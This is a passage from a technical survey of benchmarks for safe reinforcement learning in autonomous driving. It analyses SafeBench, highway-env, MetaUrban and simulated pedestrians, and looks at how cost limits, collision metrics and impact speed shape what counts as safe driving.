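Four algorithms generate the dangerous scenarios. Learning-to-Collide adjusts starting positions, which in its original version were a cyclist's, until the car crashes. AdvSim changes the paths of nearby vehicles. Carla Scenario Generator searches through settings for hand-written scenarios, and Adversarial Trajectory Optimization searches for dangerous paths that still satisfy explicit constraints. Xu and colleagues added the last two because purely adversarial methods can produce movements that break traffic rules or physical laws. A collision in such a scenario may be a poor measure of how well the car drives.

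The test agents used the reinforcement learning algorithms PPO, SAC, DDPG and its successor TD3. All had penalties for collisions and speeding in the reward, but none had a cost limit. In the main comparison, the agents observed only their distance to the next waypoint, forward speed, turning speed and whether a vehicle was in front. They could not detect a cyclist approaching from the side, so some of their crashes reflect limited sensing rather than bad decisions.

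SafeBench has ten metrics. Four concern safety (collisions, red lights, stop signs and distance driven off the road), three concern the route, and three concern smoothness and lane keeping. The overall score combines them using relative weights of 5 for collisions, 1 for each other safety metric, 0.5 for each route metric and 0.2 for each of the remaining three. Collisions therefore make up about half of the overall score, since 5/(5 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.6) is 0.495, and an agent that crashes in every scenario can still score about 0.5 if it does everything else perfectly.

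In the ordinary scenarios, the routes are the same but CARLA's autopilot drives the other vehicles.

| Agent | Overall score, ordinary | Overall score, dangerous | Fall (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDPG | 0.603 | 0.498 | 17% |
| SAC | 0.833 | 0.497 | 40% |
| TD3 | 0.830 | 0.518 | 38% |
| PPO | 0.819 | 0.622 | 24% |

SAC, TD3 and PPO performed almost equally in ordinary traffic, but PPO did clearly better in the dangerous scenarios. It averaged 0.60 collisions per dangerous scenario, compared with 0.78 for TD3 and 0.83 for SAC. It also completed 75% of the route, compared with 67% for TD3 and 65% for SAC, so it did not avoid crashes by standing still. However, PPO was the worst of the four algorithms at changing lanes and passing vehicles, and it ran more red lights than SAC or TD3.

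Xu and colleagues see a trade-off between agents' scores in ordinary and dangerous driving, but four agents are too few to establish one. PPO scores only 0.014 below SAC in ordinary driving, and DDPG scores poorly in both.

The collision rates are high partly by design. Xu and colleagues generated 3,140 scenarios, ran the four basic agents through them, and kept the 2,352 in which at least two crashed. They then reported results for the same four agents on those scenarios. If each agent behaved the same way both times, the average collision rate would be at least 0.5. SafeBench can therefore rank agents in emergencies, but its rates do not predict how often they would crash on a normal trip. The collision metric also does not account for impact speed or whether the car hit a person or another vehicle.

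Researchers still use SafeBench, mostly to compare new ways of generating dangerous scenarios. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses a large language model to propose scenarios, then alters the paths of four nearby vehicles to make the scenarios harder. It tests PPO, SAC and TD3 agents in 800 scenarios per method. *NSF-HRPT* (2026) also uses 800 scenarios of the original eight types to evaluate a system that estimates risk from a view from above the car.

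*AutoAgent0* (2026) evaluates on Fail2Drive, a CARLA benchmark of rare situations that includes 80 pairs of routes. In each pair, one route resembles the training conditions and the other tests generalisation, which helps separate an inability to drive from an inability to cope with something new. *BranchDrive* (2026) keeps the route, scenario and random seed fixed and changes only what the ego vehicle does from a chosen moment. Researchers can then check whether a different action would have prevented a collision, which SafeBench's collision rate does not show. Both CARLA benchmarks measure driving performance but do not set a cost limit for training.

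### What simulation speed allows

CARLA's detailed physics and graphics make training slow. Zhang and colleagues needed 2,557 seconds to train PPO-LTL for 100,000 steps in CARLA, but only 235 seconds for 200,000 steps in ZonesEnv, so CARLA was about 22 times slower per step. The temporal logic added less than 1% to plain PPO's training time in CARLA, so the slowness comes from running the simulator and learning from its images.

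At 39 steps per second, the one million steps used to train each agent in *SafeRL-Kit* would take about seven hours, and SafeDreamer's four million would take 28 hours. Zhang and colleagues tested eight methods and 20 variants with three seeds each, which makes 84 training runs, or about 60 hours if all took equally long. Running all 84 for a million steps each would have taken about 25 days on the same machine. Several copies of the simulator can run in parallel, but each must compute its own physics and images.

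Researchers with a fixed budget must choose between more methods, more seeds and longer training. Zhang and colleagues chose many configurations and short runs, which gave each agent a fifth of the steps that Li and colleagues used in MetaDrive. The short training probably explains much of the low route completion. Delavari and colleagues report that other CARLA researchers, limited by their hardware, have also stopped training well before their agents converged.

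Testing also takes a long time. In SafeBench, agents took about 17 seconds to complete a route. At that rate, the 2,352 scenarios require 11 hours of simulated driving for one agent, and about 180 hours for all 16 combinations of algorithm and observation type that Xu and colleagues built. They report no error bars for the driving results, so the small differences between agents, such as the 0.003 between SAC and TD3 in ordinary traffic, may disappear if the agents are retrained.

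## Safety tasks in highway-env

highway-env, which Leurent released in 2018, avoids CARLA's slow physics and images by simulating traffic in two dimensions and giving the agent the positions and speeds of nearby cars as numbers. Researchers use it to test constrained methods cheaply, and they write the costs themselves.

### Five actions and rule-driven traffic

The agent usually chooses among five high-level actions. On a motorway, it can change lanes to the left or right, speed up, slow down, or keep its current lane and speed. At an intersection, it can speed up, slow down, turn left, turn right or go straight. A separate controller turns each choice into steering and acceleration, so the agent does not have to learn to stay in its lane.

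The other cars follow simple rules. In some studies, they use the Intelligent Driver Model, the formula that also controls MetaDrive's traffic. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a linear formula that behaves similarly. Changing the formula's settings can make every other driver keep a larger or smaller distance.

### When crashing pays

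According to Lindner and colleagues, the standard intersection task rewards speed and reaching the goal, and penalizes crashing and leaving the road.

*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (Jiang, Mai and colleagues, 2023) gives the reward weights for a task on a four-lane motorway with 50 other vehicles. The reward is −1 for a collision, up to 0.4 for high speed, and 0.1 for driving in the rightmost lane. The speed reward applies between 20 and 30, presumably in metres per second (72 to 108 km/h). In the paper's merging task, the agent also loses 0.5 for merging at a speed below 30, half the penalty for a collision.

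A worked example shows what such weights encourage. Suppose that the speed reward rises evenly from 0 at 20 m/s to 0.4 at 30 m/s, that a trip has 40 steps with a reward at each, and that a crash ends the trip. A careful driver who stays in the right lane at 25 m/s earns 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3 per step, or 12 per trip. A fast driver who uses the other lanes at 30 m/s earns 0.4 per step, or 16 per trip. If the fast driver crashes halfway, the trip earns 8 − 1 = 7. With a crash on a fraction p of trips, the fast driver's average return is

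16 − 9p,

which is higher than 12 as long as p is below 44%. A driver who crashes on four trips in ten therefore outscores one who never crashes.

A crash loses the driver nine points, eight because the trip ends and one from the penalty. The penalty would have to exceed 32 to make careful driving the better choice when the fast driver crashes on one trip in ten, and 392 when it crashes on one trip in a hundred. Ray and colleagues described this difficulty with fixed weights. Giving each crash a cost of 1 and limiting the average cost to 0.01 per trip instead directly limits crashes to one trip in a hundred.

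### Four limits at an intersection

Lindner and colleagues replaced the standard intersection reward with one for reaching a chosen exit, plus preferences about speed and heading. They moved safety into four separate costs, each 1 in a step when the event occurs and 0 otherwise:

| Event | Limit |
|---|---|
| Exceeding the speed limit | 0.20 |
| Being too close to another car | 0.20 |
| Colliding with another car | 0.05 |
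| Being off the road | 0.10 |

Separate limits prevent an agent from offsetting a collision with careful driving elsewhere, as it could if one total covered all four events. The collision limit is hard to interpret because Lindner and colleagues explain it as a maximum share of steps but formally define it as a limit on the discounted total per trip. Under their explanation, a car that crashes in the last step of every 25-step trip would meet the limit, with collisions in 4% of its steps. Under the formal definition, a collision in one early step would be acceptable on only about one trip in twenty.

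CoCoRL infers these limits from examples of safe driving. It describes each example driver by how often the four events occur. Since the costs are averages, a mixture of two safe drivers is also safe. For example, if one driver speeds in 20% of steps and never gets too close, and another gets too close in 20% of steps and never speeds, alternating between them produces each event in 10% of steps. CoCoRL treats all such mixtures as safe and rules out everything else.

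CoCoRL is very cautious. A driver who speeds in 20% of steps and is too close in another 20% would meet both limits, but CoCoRL excludes that combination until an example shows it. With only these two examples, it would even exclude a driver who never did either, because it does not assume that fewer events are safer. A person also still has to choose the four events that count as unsafe, and CoCoRL learns how much of each is allowed.

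To find a policy, Lindner and colleagues sample many driving controllers and rank them by the number of limits they break, then by the size of the violations, and then by reward. They use the best controllers to generate the next sample. When the search finds no safe policy, the car falls back on stopping before the intersection, which satisfies the limits but earns no reward.

They compared CoCoRL with two ways of learning from the same examples. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would explain the examples. The other baseline simply reuses the best example driver for each new task. All the example drivers were optimised controllers, not people. The tests covered three situations:

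- With the same tasks and traffic, CoCoRL's policies stayed within all four limits and earned high returns after about 200 examples. Reusing an example driver worked better still, because it avoided the search.
- With examples of left and right turns only, CoCoRL could still drive straight on safely. Reusing an example failed because none went straight.
- With examples from defensive traffic and a test among aggressive drivers, CoCoRL again stayed within the limits, while the reused drivers became unsafe.

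Inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes but broke the limits on speed and distance, particularly after the task changed. Lindner and colleagues suggest that its learned penalty was the wrong size for the new reward. This supports their case for limits, which mean the same thing when the reward changes. Measuring only collisions would have hidden the difference between the methods, because crashes also lowered the reward, so even the unsafe policies mostly avoided them.

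### Fast driving in one lane

Jiang and colleagues limit the time the agent spends above a given speed in the rightmost lane. They do not state the speed or the time limit in their description of the task. Collisions remain part of the reward, so an agent can stay within the limit and still crash.

An agent also loses little reward by meeting the limit. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, driving at 30 m/s earns 0.5 per step in the right lane and 0.4 in another lane. The agent can therefore avoid the cost entirely by changing lanes without slowing down, which reduces its reward by 20%. Like the speeding cost in DSRL, this cost applies even on an empty road.

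The method is more interesting than the task. Jiang and colleagues add the cost accumulated so far on the trip to the agent's observation, so the agent can tell how much of the limit remains. They then subtract a penalty only on trips that exceed the limit. If D is a trip's total cost, d the limit and λ the weight, the penalty is

λD if D > d, and 0 otherwise.

With λ = 1 and a limit of 8, a trip with a cost of 8 has no penalty, and one with a cost of 9 has a penalty of 9. A variant penalises only the excess, so the second trip's penalty would be 1. Both penalties apply to each trip separately, so safe trips cannot offset a dangerous one. As λ grows without bound, the best policy never exceeds the limit.

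Jiang and colleagues also prove how large λ must be to keep the probability of exceeding the limit below a chosen value α. It is enough that

λ ≥ (J_free − J_strict) / (α · d),

where J_free is the best possible return without a limit and J_strict is the best return if every trip must meet it. If these are 16 and 12, the limit is 8 and α is 5%, then λ must be at least 4/(0.05 × 8) = 10. In practice, nobody knows the two returns before training. Jiang and colleagues start λ at 2 and reduce it by 5% whenever the highest recent cost is below the limit, down to a minimum of 0.1. The guarantee covers their trained agents only if λ happens to stay high enough and training finds the best policy.

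Jiang and colleagues trained for 25,000 episodes and averaged five runs. The version based on SAC earned high rewards on the motorway while meeting the average limit. When its observation included the accumulated cost but there was no penalty, it was safe but more cautious than necessary. A version based on DQN, an algorithm that estimates the value of each available action, learned slowly on the motorway and failed at merging. They attribute this to the larger number of situations that the accumulated cost creates.

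### Risky and unnecessary moves while merging

Li, Yuan and colleagues (2025) built their own merging task in highway-env for *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic*. The car starts on a slip road, 80 metres before a 70-metre merging zone. All vehicles start at 17 to 27 m/s. During training, an episode ends when the car reaches its goal or collides.

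The cost at each step is the sum of three parts:

- a cost for a collision
- a cost for risky behaviour, when the car is likely to hit another vehicle or run out of road, or when another vehicle blocks the target lane
- a cost for an unexpected decision, such as steering right after the car has already merged

A vehicle blocks the lane if it is within 5 metres along the road and its speed differs by no more than 1.5 m/s. This part of the cost counts danger before contact, which MetaDrive's cost does not. But a single limit covers all three parts, so an agent can offset more crashes with fewer pointless steering commands, even though the two are not comparable.

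Hand-written rules set the limit between 0 and 0.1, based on the user's tolerance for risk and the density of traffic. With a tolerance of 45% and a fairly low density of 0.57, for example, the limit is 0.0595. Li, Yuan and colleagues present this as a way to match the car to its user. The calculation does not include the risk tolerance of people in other cars, although they share the danger.

Their own results also weaken the case for letting users choose the limit. Of the four limits they tested (0.1, 0.05, 0.01 and 0.001), 0.01 gave both the lowest cost and the highest reward, so a user who accepted more risk would gain nothing from it.

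A shield checks each action before the car carries it out. It predicts the car's path, assuming other cars hold their speed, and replaces a dangerous action, usually with braking. Li, Yuan and colleagues give a proof that the shield lowers the expected cost, but they assume that the replacement leads to a lower cost at every later step, which is most of what they need to prove.

The agents were trained in medium traffic and tested on 400 trips at each of three traffic densities. SACD is a version of SAC that chooses from a fixed list of actions, and Dueling DQN is a variant of DQN. The table averages the cost over the three densities and converts the published collision rates into counts.

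| Method | Cost limit | Shield | Average cost | Collisions in 1,200 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling DQN | No | No | 0.29 | 9 |
| PPO | No | No | 0.02 | 11 |
| SACD | No | No | 0.26 | 9 |
| SACD with a Lagrange multiplier | Yes | No | 0.13 | 5 |
| The same with a shield | Yes | Yes | 0.02 | 8 |
| Full method | Yes | Yes | 0.02 | 5 |

The full method also learns from several steps of reward and cost at once. Compared with plain SACD, it reduced the average cost by more than 90%, but collisions fell only from nine to five. If both agents had the same true collision rate, a gap at least that large would arise by chance about 42% of the time.

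Adding the shield lowered the cost from 0.13 to 0.02 without reducing collisions. One reason is that the agent receives the cost of the shield's replacement action instead of the action it chose. If it tries to steer right after merging, the shield cancels the command, and the agent receives no cost for it. The low cost therefore partly reflects how well the shield prevents the events that incur a cost.

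PPO is the clearest example that low cost does not guarantee few collisions. It had no cost limit, yet its average cost was as low as the full method's and would have met a limit of 0.1. It still had the most collisions of any learning agent in the table.

A trip counts as a success only if the car reaches the goal with a total cost below 0.5. In dense traffic, Dueling DQN succeeded on 87.0% of trips and the full method on 99.0%. Dueling DQN collided on only 1.3% of those trips, so most of its failures came from risky behaviour or a missed merge.

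The full method had five collisions in 1,200 trips. Each merge took about 11 seconds, so it crashed roughly once every 46 minutes of merging. A lattice planner, which compares a large set of possible paths without learning, merged about a second faster but had about 20 collisions.

### What a simple simulator can test

highway-env is well suited to the question of whether an algorithm can respect several limits at once. In Lindner and colleagues' task, the limits pull in different directions, and a researcher can check each one separately. It also allows controlled changes, such as replacing defensive drivers with aggressive ones while the road stays the same. CARLA can do this too, but repetition there is expensive. Lindner and colleagues ran 450 experiments for each method they tested, and Li, Yuan and colleagues trained their agents for 500,000 steps on a machine with a four-core laptop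 processor.

A method that breaks a speed limit in these tasks, even with exact positions, five actions and predictable traffic, is unlikely to do better with richer physics. Success is weaker evidence than failure, because the tasks omit much of what makes driving dangerous. The agent receives the coordinates of other cars, so it never has to detect them. Li, Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their controller's motion model ignores friction and inertia, which makes it unsuitable for precise control in highly dynamic conditions, which include many emergencies.

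The costs also measure harm poorly. In all three studies, they cover only vehicles, lanes, speed and the edge of the road, and do not include hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Lindner and colleagues' collision indicator is 1 at any impact speed, and Jiang and colleagues' cost leaves out collisions. The three methods cannot be ranked against one another, because keeping out of the right lane, rarely tailgating at a junction and merging without unnecessary steering are unrelated requirements.

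## Pedestrians in driving benchmarks

A benchmark can measure harm to pedestrians and cyclists only if it simulates them. The safety tasks in highway-env involve only vehicles, and MetaDrive's generated roads have no pedestrians or cyclists. CARLA has both, and its Leaderboard includes scenarios where the vehicle encounters them. MetaUrban, a simulator that extends MetaDrive's design to pavements, adds crowds.

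*MetaUrban* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2024) lists one human figure available in MetaDrive, 49 in CARLA and 1,100 in MetaUrban. The figures' appearance matters to an agent that drives by camera, but the collision rate depends more on how they move.

### How a pedestrian's movement affects the collision rate

In log replay, simulated people repeat recorded movements and ignore the ego vehicle. Suppose a recorded car travelled 80 metres to a crossing at 10 m/s and passed it after 8 seconds, and a pedestrian stepped out 2 seconds later. An agent that drives the same stretch more cautiously, at 8 m/s, arrives after 10 seconds, just as the pedestrian steps out. A real person would have seen the car and waited, but the replayed one steps out anyway, and the more cautious agent hits them. Replay can also hide danger, because a person who stayed on the kerb in the recording stays there however badly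 the agent drives.

A scripted pedestrian follows instructions written in advance, such as stepping out when the car is 20 metres away. This gives every agent the same emergency, which makes comparisons fair. But an agent that encounters the same script often enough can learn to brake where the pedestrian always appears. Its low collision rate then comes from memorising that location, and it may still hit someone who steps out elsewhere.

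A reactive pedestrian responds to the car, which avoids the artificial collisions that occur when pedestrians replay recorded paths. But if the pedestrian dodges a car that failed to brake, the simulator records no collision, and the driver looks safer than it was. MetaDrive's reactive traffic hides bad driving in the same way. Collision rates therefore depend partly on how well the simulated pedestrians dodge, so rates measured with different pedestrian models are not comparable.

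### Recorded people in MetaDrive

ScenarioEnv, the MetaDrive environment that recreates recorded traffic, can include the pedestrians and cyclists from the recording. A constrained reinforcement learning study that uses it would have to show that its cost function accounts for them. It would also have to state whether their recorded movements are replayed, because if they are, cautious driving could cause collisions, as in the example above.

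Recordings also contain few emergencies. Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Realistic Safety-Critical Scenarios for Vehicle-Pedestrian Interactions*, measured this with a form of time to collision that follows curved paths and estimates how many seconds remain before a car and a pedestrian meet if both continue as they are. This time fell below five seconds in only 25% of vehicle-pedestrian encounters in Argoverse 2, a set of recordings from six American cities, compared with 56% in TGSIM, which includes recordings from Chicago and Washington. Pu and colleagues describe Waymo Open Motion and nuScenes, two other large sets, as mostly routine traffic. An agent could drive safely through many such scenes without showing how it handles a person who steps out late.

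### CARLA's pedestrian controller

CARLA moves its ordinary pedestrians with a rule-based controller called the AI walker. In *A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations*, Wang, Ebel and colleagues (2026) checked it for ten crossing behaviours documented in studies of real people. They report that it shows three: hesitating at the kerb, abandoning a crossing, and crossing all lanes in one go. The missing behaviours include accepting shorter gaps after a long wait, and running or stepping back when a car comes too close.

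Pu and colleagues measured how often CARLA's default pedestrians yield, meaning that they stop or hold back for the car. The rate was below 20% at every combination of car speed and distance, so the researchers conclude that these pedestrians do not respond to the approaching car. The yields they did record may be pauses that have little to do with traffic. With such pedestrians, avoiding a collision is almost entirely the driver's job. This makes the test demanding, but it overstates how often the same driving would hit people who also look out for themselves.

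The Leaderboard's staged crossings recur throughout its public training routes, so an entry can learn what kind of crossing to expect on the secret test routes, but not where. Wang and colleagues warn that researchers may underestimate risk because scripted pedestrians do not hesitate, start crossing and then retreat, or suddenly change speed as real people do.

### A pedestrian trained by reinforcement learning

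Wang and colleagues trained a replacement for the AI walker with PPO. Their pedestrian notices only the two nearest approaching vehicles in each lane, within 70 metres, and misjudges their distance slightly. Every 0.3 seconds it chooses to stop, walk, run or step back, and a change of movement begins after a delay that averages 0.35 seconds. The reward balances safety against time and effort:

| Event | Reward |
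|---|---|
| Reaching the other side | +40 |
| Being hit by a vehicle | −120 |
| Each 0.1 seconds that pass | −0.02 |
| Coming within 3 metres of a vehicle without contact | −3 |
| Running | −0.5 |
| Stepping back | −0.1 |
| Each 1% of the crossing completed | +0.05 |

These values make the pedestrian surprisingly willing to take risks. An episode lasts at most a minute, and waiting for all of it gives a reward of −12, while a successful crossing gives about 45. If we ignore discounting and the smaller terms, crossing with a probability p of being hit has an expected reward of 45 − 165p, which is better than −12 as long as p is below about 35%. Few people would accept such a risk to save a minute, though the pedestrian can usually avoid it by waiting for a safer gap.

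For most of the ten behaviours, Wang and colleagues checked only whether the model changed in the same direction as people do. In 6,000 crossings, it hesitated, turned back and crossed lane by lane more often in denser traffic. The increase in running was too small to be convincing. Like people in an earlier controlled experiment, the model accepted a gap more readily when the car was more seconds away. For the same number of seconds, it accepted the gap more readily when the car was faster, and therefore farther off. It started crossing earlier for a car that stopped 8 metres away than for one that stopped at 4 metres. The exact timings did not match the human ones.

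The trained pedestrian crossed successfully in 82.3% of 10,000 episodes, failed to cross in 10.2% and was hit in 7.5%. In the same traffic, cars hit the AI walker in 23.3% of 2,000 episodes. On a map it had not trained on, the trained pedestrian was hit in 9.5% of episodes, or 8.2% after further training there.

Wang and colleagues describe the 7.5% collision rate as much closer to human data than the AI walker's rate, but acknowledge that it exceeds real collision rates. At 7.5%, a person who crossed four roads a day would be hit about twice a week. The rate is high partly because they turned off yielding to pedestrians in the training traffic and did not show the model the traffic lights. It was measured among CARLA's own cars, so it does not show how often a trained driving agent would hit this pedestrian.

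The model covers only single pedestrians at marked crossings, not cyclists, groups or people who cross elsewhere. In that setting, it is a better test than the AI walker because whether its pedestrian steps back depends on the traffic. An agent trained with it could still learn that the pedestrian steps back and drive more aggressively as a result.

### Generating dangerous encounters

Pu and colleagues address the shortage of emergencies in recordings. They train a car and a pedestrian together, in three stages:

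1. The pair learns from 336 dangerous encounters filmed by drones, which contain 9,443 time steps, or about 16 minutes. The reward is higher the more closely their speeds match the recorded ones.
2. The pair practises in CARLA. When the estimated time to collision falls below five seconds, the learned policies take over from CARLA's controllers. Both agents lose 200 points for a collision and gain 100 for reaching their goal, before weighting, and a speed term discourages unnatural movement.
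3. The trained pair generates a dataset of 198,157 encounters.

In all of these encounters, a car turns right at one of two intersections while a pedestrian crosses. Pu and colleagues chose right turns because drivers may often make them while people are crossing, without a signal to separate cars and pedestrians.

On 67 recorded encounters kept out of training, the pair's predicted positions were off by 0.072 metres on average. The best of five rival methods, which Pu and colleagues rebuilt or retrained on the same data, was off by 0.821 metres. Most of this accuracy came from the recordings, since the error was already 0.078 metres before the practice in CARLA. The practice may matter more in situations absent from the recordings, but this test could not measure that.

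Pu and colleagues also asked 51 people with a background in transport to rate the realism of 12 short videos from 1 to 5, and kept the answers of 44. CARLA's default encounters averaged between 2.29 and 2.57, and the generated ones between 3.96 and 4.08. The generated and real encounters differed by 0.01 points on average. Six of the seven excluded raters had given high scores with little variation, so they may have found the CARLA videos realistic too. Excluding them widens the gap between the CARLA videos and the others, but does not explain why the generated and real videos scored alike. All the videos showed the scene from above, which hides gestures and glances.

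The generated pedestrians respond plausibly to danger. They yielded more than 60% of the time when a car was within 5 metres and had been moving faster than 2.5 m/s. Conflicts, which Pu and colleagues define as a time to collision of two seconds or less, became more common as either the car or the pedestrian moved faster. CARLA's default controllers produced high conflict rates at most speeds, with an odd dip when both moved at 1.5 to 2.5 m/s.

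The dataset contains fixed paths, so a new driving agent tested on it would again face replayed pedestrians that cannot react to it. Pu and colleagues also propose placing the trained pedestrian policy in the simulator, where it can react. That policy learned with a partner that was also trying to avoid a collision, so it may respond less realistically to a reckless driver. As with SafeBench, a collision rate measured in encounters selected for danger does not apply to ordinary trips.

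### MetaUrban's crowded pavements

MetaUrban keeps MetaDrive's road blocks, numbered scenarios and rule-driven cars, but the agent in its main experiments is a delivery robot on the pavement. Pedestrians, cyclists, skateboarders, scooter riders, wheelchair users and other robots move around it. Wu and colleagues generated 12,800 scenes for training and 1,000 for testing, with ten moving agents per street block. Another 100 scenes use a type of pavement and objects that the robot has not encountered.

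A central planner plans the crowd's paths so that its members do not collide. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these agents follow deterministic rules and do not interact as real people do. The crowd therefore probably resembles a replayed one, in which people avoid each other but do not make way for the robot.

In the paper's task with a moving crowd, Wu and colleagues add 1 to the cost at each time step in which the robot is in contact with a person, another agent, a vehicle or an object. The cost function in MetaUrban's documentation has no branch for people, but it belongs to the static environment, and the paper's static task has no moving people to hit. The documentation does not include the dynamic environment's cost function, so the code for that environment may well match the paper.

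Even the published definition penalises hitting a person no more than hitting a litter bin. As in MetaDrive, the lidar readings barely distinguish the two. In the static task, one time step of contact cancels the reward for two metres of progress. If the crowd task keeps those weights, the robot loses little reward by briefly touching someone as it passes. The crowd task also penalises coming within 0.2 metres of another agent, which discourages the closest passes.

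Wu and colleagues tested PPO and two constrained versions, PPO-Lag and PPO-ET, with a cost limit of 1 per episode. PPO-ET stops a training episode once its cost exceeds a set value. The table shows the results with a moving crowd.

| Method | Success, test scenes | Cost, test scenes | Cost per successful trip (calculated) | Success, unfamiliar scenes | Cost, unfamiliar scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
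| PPO | 34% | 0.66 | 1.9 | 24% | 0.51 |
| PPO-Lag | 17% | 0.33 | 1.9 | 8% | 0.50 |
| PPO-ET | 5% | 0.26 | 5.2 | 2% | 0.62 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the constrained methods greatly improve safety at the expense of success. In the test scenes, PPO-Lag had half the cost of PPO but also half as many successful trips, so the cost per successful trip was the same. In the unfamiliar scenes, it succeeded a third as often as PPO at almost the same cost. The results on the task without a crowd support their conclusion better, though the robot had only objects to avoid. In that task's unfamiliar scenes, PPO-Lag raised the success rate from 49% to 60% and lowered the cost from 0.78 to 0.53.

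Plain PPO also stayed within the limit in all of these tests. If its training costs were similar, the limit barely constrained it, and a Lagrange multiplier would have fallen towards zero. PPO-Lag's lower cost in the test scenes could then come from an early phase of training or from differences in set-up, such as its use of 50 parallel environments instead of 128. A limit well below 0.5 would have tested the constrained methods properly.

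A separate experiment supports training among more people. A robot trained with ten pedestrians per 100 metres had a cost of 0.51 and succeeded on 24% of trips. When the same number of pedestrians appeared only at intersections, which Wu and colleagues consider typical of driving simulators, the cost rose to 0.74 and success fell to 10%. They interpret a higher cost as more collisions with pedestrians, but the cost also counts collisions with objects, so it does not measure how many people the robot hit.

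When Wu and colleagues lowered the robot's maximum speed to 10 km/h, its success rate at intersections rose from 41% to 56%, but its cost also rose, from 1.50 to 1.64. Slower contact would probably do less damage, but this cost, like MetaDrive's, is calculated without regard to impact speed.

### A separate limit for hitting people

No published study appears to train a driving agent with a separate cost limit for collisions with people. Lindner and colleagues came closest by setting a separate limit for collisions in highway-env, but those collisions were with cars. Zhang and colleagues' method in CARLA gives each rule its own multiplier, so it could include a rule about people, but their collision rule did not treat people separately.

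Such a limit is easy to write down. The agent would

maximise J_R(π)

subject to J_other(π) ≤ d_other and J_people(π) ≤ d_people,

where J_people is the average cost from contact with people and J_other covers everything else. The agent could then no longer offset hitting a pedestrian by hitting fewer cones. With MetaUrban's single limit of 1, by contrast, a robot could touch a person for one time step on every trip and still pass.

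Training to a very low limit is harder because the events become too rare to learn from. Wu and colleagues update the policy every 25,600 steps, or about 26 trips of the maximum length. If the limit allowed one step of contact with a person in 1,000 trips, a robot exactly at the limit would produce such a step in about one batch in 39. The multiplier would fall slightly after each of the other 38 batches and then jump. Rare events also make testing difficult. With 95% confidence, 1,000 trips without hitting anyone would show only that the true rate is below about three in 1,000. Showing that it is below one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 such trips.

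Near misses are more common than collisions and would give the agent more to learn from, but the number counted depends on how they are defined. Pu and colleagues compared their time-to-collision measure with post-encroachment time, the gap between one road user leaving a spot and the other arriving there. They found 21.3% fewer conflicts with post-encroachment time, because it is undefined when the two never cross the same spot. A cost function based on it would not count a near miss in which the pedestrian escaped by jumping back to the kerb.

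## What the costs leave out about injury, fault and exposure

A separate limit for hitting people would still treat every such collision alike, even though how badly the person is hurt depends heavily on the car's speed. Road safety researchers have measured this relationship, so simulated collisions can be converted into an estimate of deaths if the simulator records impact speed.

### Impact speed and the risk of death

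An injury risk curve gives the estimated probability of injury or death at each impact speed. Tefft (2011), in *Impact Speed and a Pedestrian's Risk of Severe Injury or Death*, estimated one for the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety from data on 422 pedestrians aged 15 or over who were struck by vehicles in six American cities between 1994 and 1998. Severe crashes were over-represented in the sample, where 15.6% of the pedestrians died, compared with 8.3% in similar crashes nationwide. Tefft weighted the cases to match the national proportions because the raw data would have made every speed look deadlier than it was.

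Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, applied the same kind of weighting to 202 crashes from 2015 to 2022. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. For a pedestrian and a vehicle that match the sample's averages, their formula reduces to

p(death) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = −3.28 + 0.123 × (v − 42.79)

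and v is the impact speed in km/h. Each additional 10 km/h multiplies the odds of death by about 3.4. The full formula also includes the pedestrian's age and sex and the height of the vehicle's front end.

| Risk of death | Impact speed, Tefft | Impact speed, Monfort and Mueller |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 37 km/h | 50 km/h |
| 25% | 51 km/h | 59 km/h |
| 50% | 68 km/h | 68 km/h |
| 75% | 80 km/h | 77 km/h |
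| 90% | 93 km/h | 86 km/h |

The two curves meet at 68 km/h but differ widely at ordinary town speeds. At 37 km/h, a pedestrian's risk of death is 10% on Tefft's curve and about 2% under the newer formula. Monfort and Mueller had expected pedestrians to face greater risk than in the 1990s, because large vehicles have become more common in the United States. In German data, the risk reaches 10% at a still higher speed, 56 km/h.

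The risk of injury also depends on the person struck and the vehicle. Tefft found that a 70-year-old struck at 40 km/h faces about the same risk of severe injury or death as a 30-year-old struck at 56 km/h. In Monfort and Mueller's data, raising the impact speed from 24 to 56 km/h increased the risk of serious injury from 9% to 52% for a car of median height, and from 11% to 91% for a pickup truck of median height. Both studies left out young children.

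### Equal cost, different numbers of deaths

According to IIHS's *Vehicle height compounds dangers of speed for pedestrians* (2024), a pedestrian struck at 32 km/h has a 1% risk of dying and an 18% risk of serious injury. At 56 km/h, the risks are 19% and 67%. Suppose three policies each drive 10,000 trips in a simulator where every collision with a pedestrian lasts one step and has a cost of 1. The collision counts are invented.

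| Policy | Pedestrians hit | Impact speed | Cost per trip | Expected serious injuries, including deaths | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 32 km/h | 0.01 | 18 | 1 |
| B | 100 | 56 km/h | 0.01 | 67 | 19 |
| C | 200 | 32 km/h | 0.02 | 36 | 2 |

A and B have the same cost, but B kills 19 times as many people. B meets a cost limit of 0.01 and C exceeds it, although B kills more than nine times as many people as C.

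The same flaw affects what an agent learns. When a pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, braking from 56 to 32 km/h reduces the risk of death from 19% to 1%. The collision has a cost of 1 at either speed, so the agent gains nothing from braking. If the cost is added at every step of contact, and the slower impact keeps the car and the pedestrian in contact for longer, braking increases the total cost.

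The cost of a collision in MetaDrive depends on how long the simulator's collision flag stays on. The cost function in MetaDrive's documentation reads this flag at each step, but other code sets it. If the flag stays on throughout the contact, as Li and colleagues' definition implies, dragging a traffic cone under the bumper for three seconds has a cost of 30, while a brief impact at 80 km/h has a cost of 1. If the flag registers only the first touch, both have a cost of 1. Researchers can find out which applies by pushing a car against a barrier and printing the cost at every step, and they should report the result.

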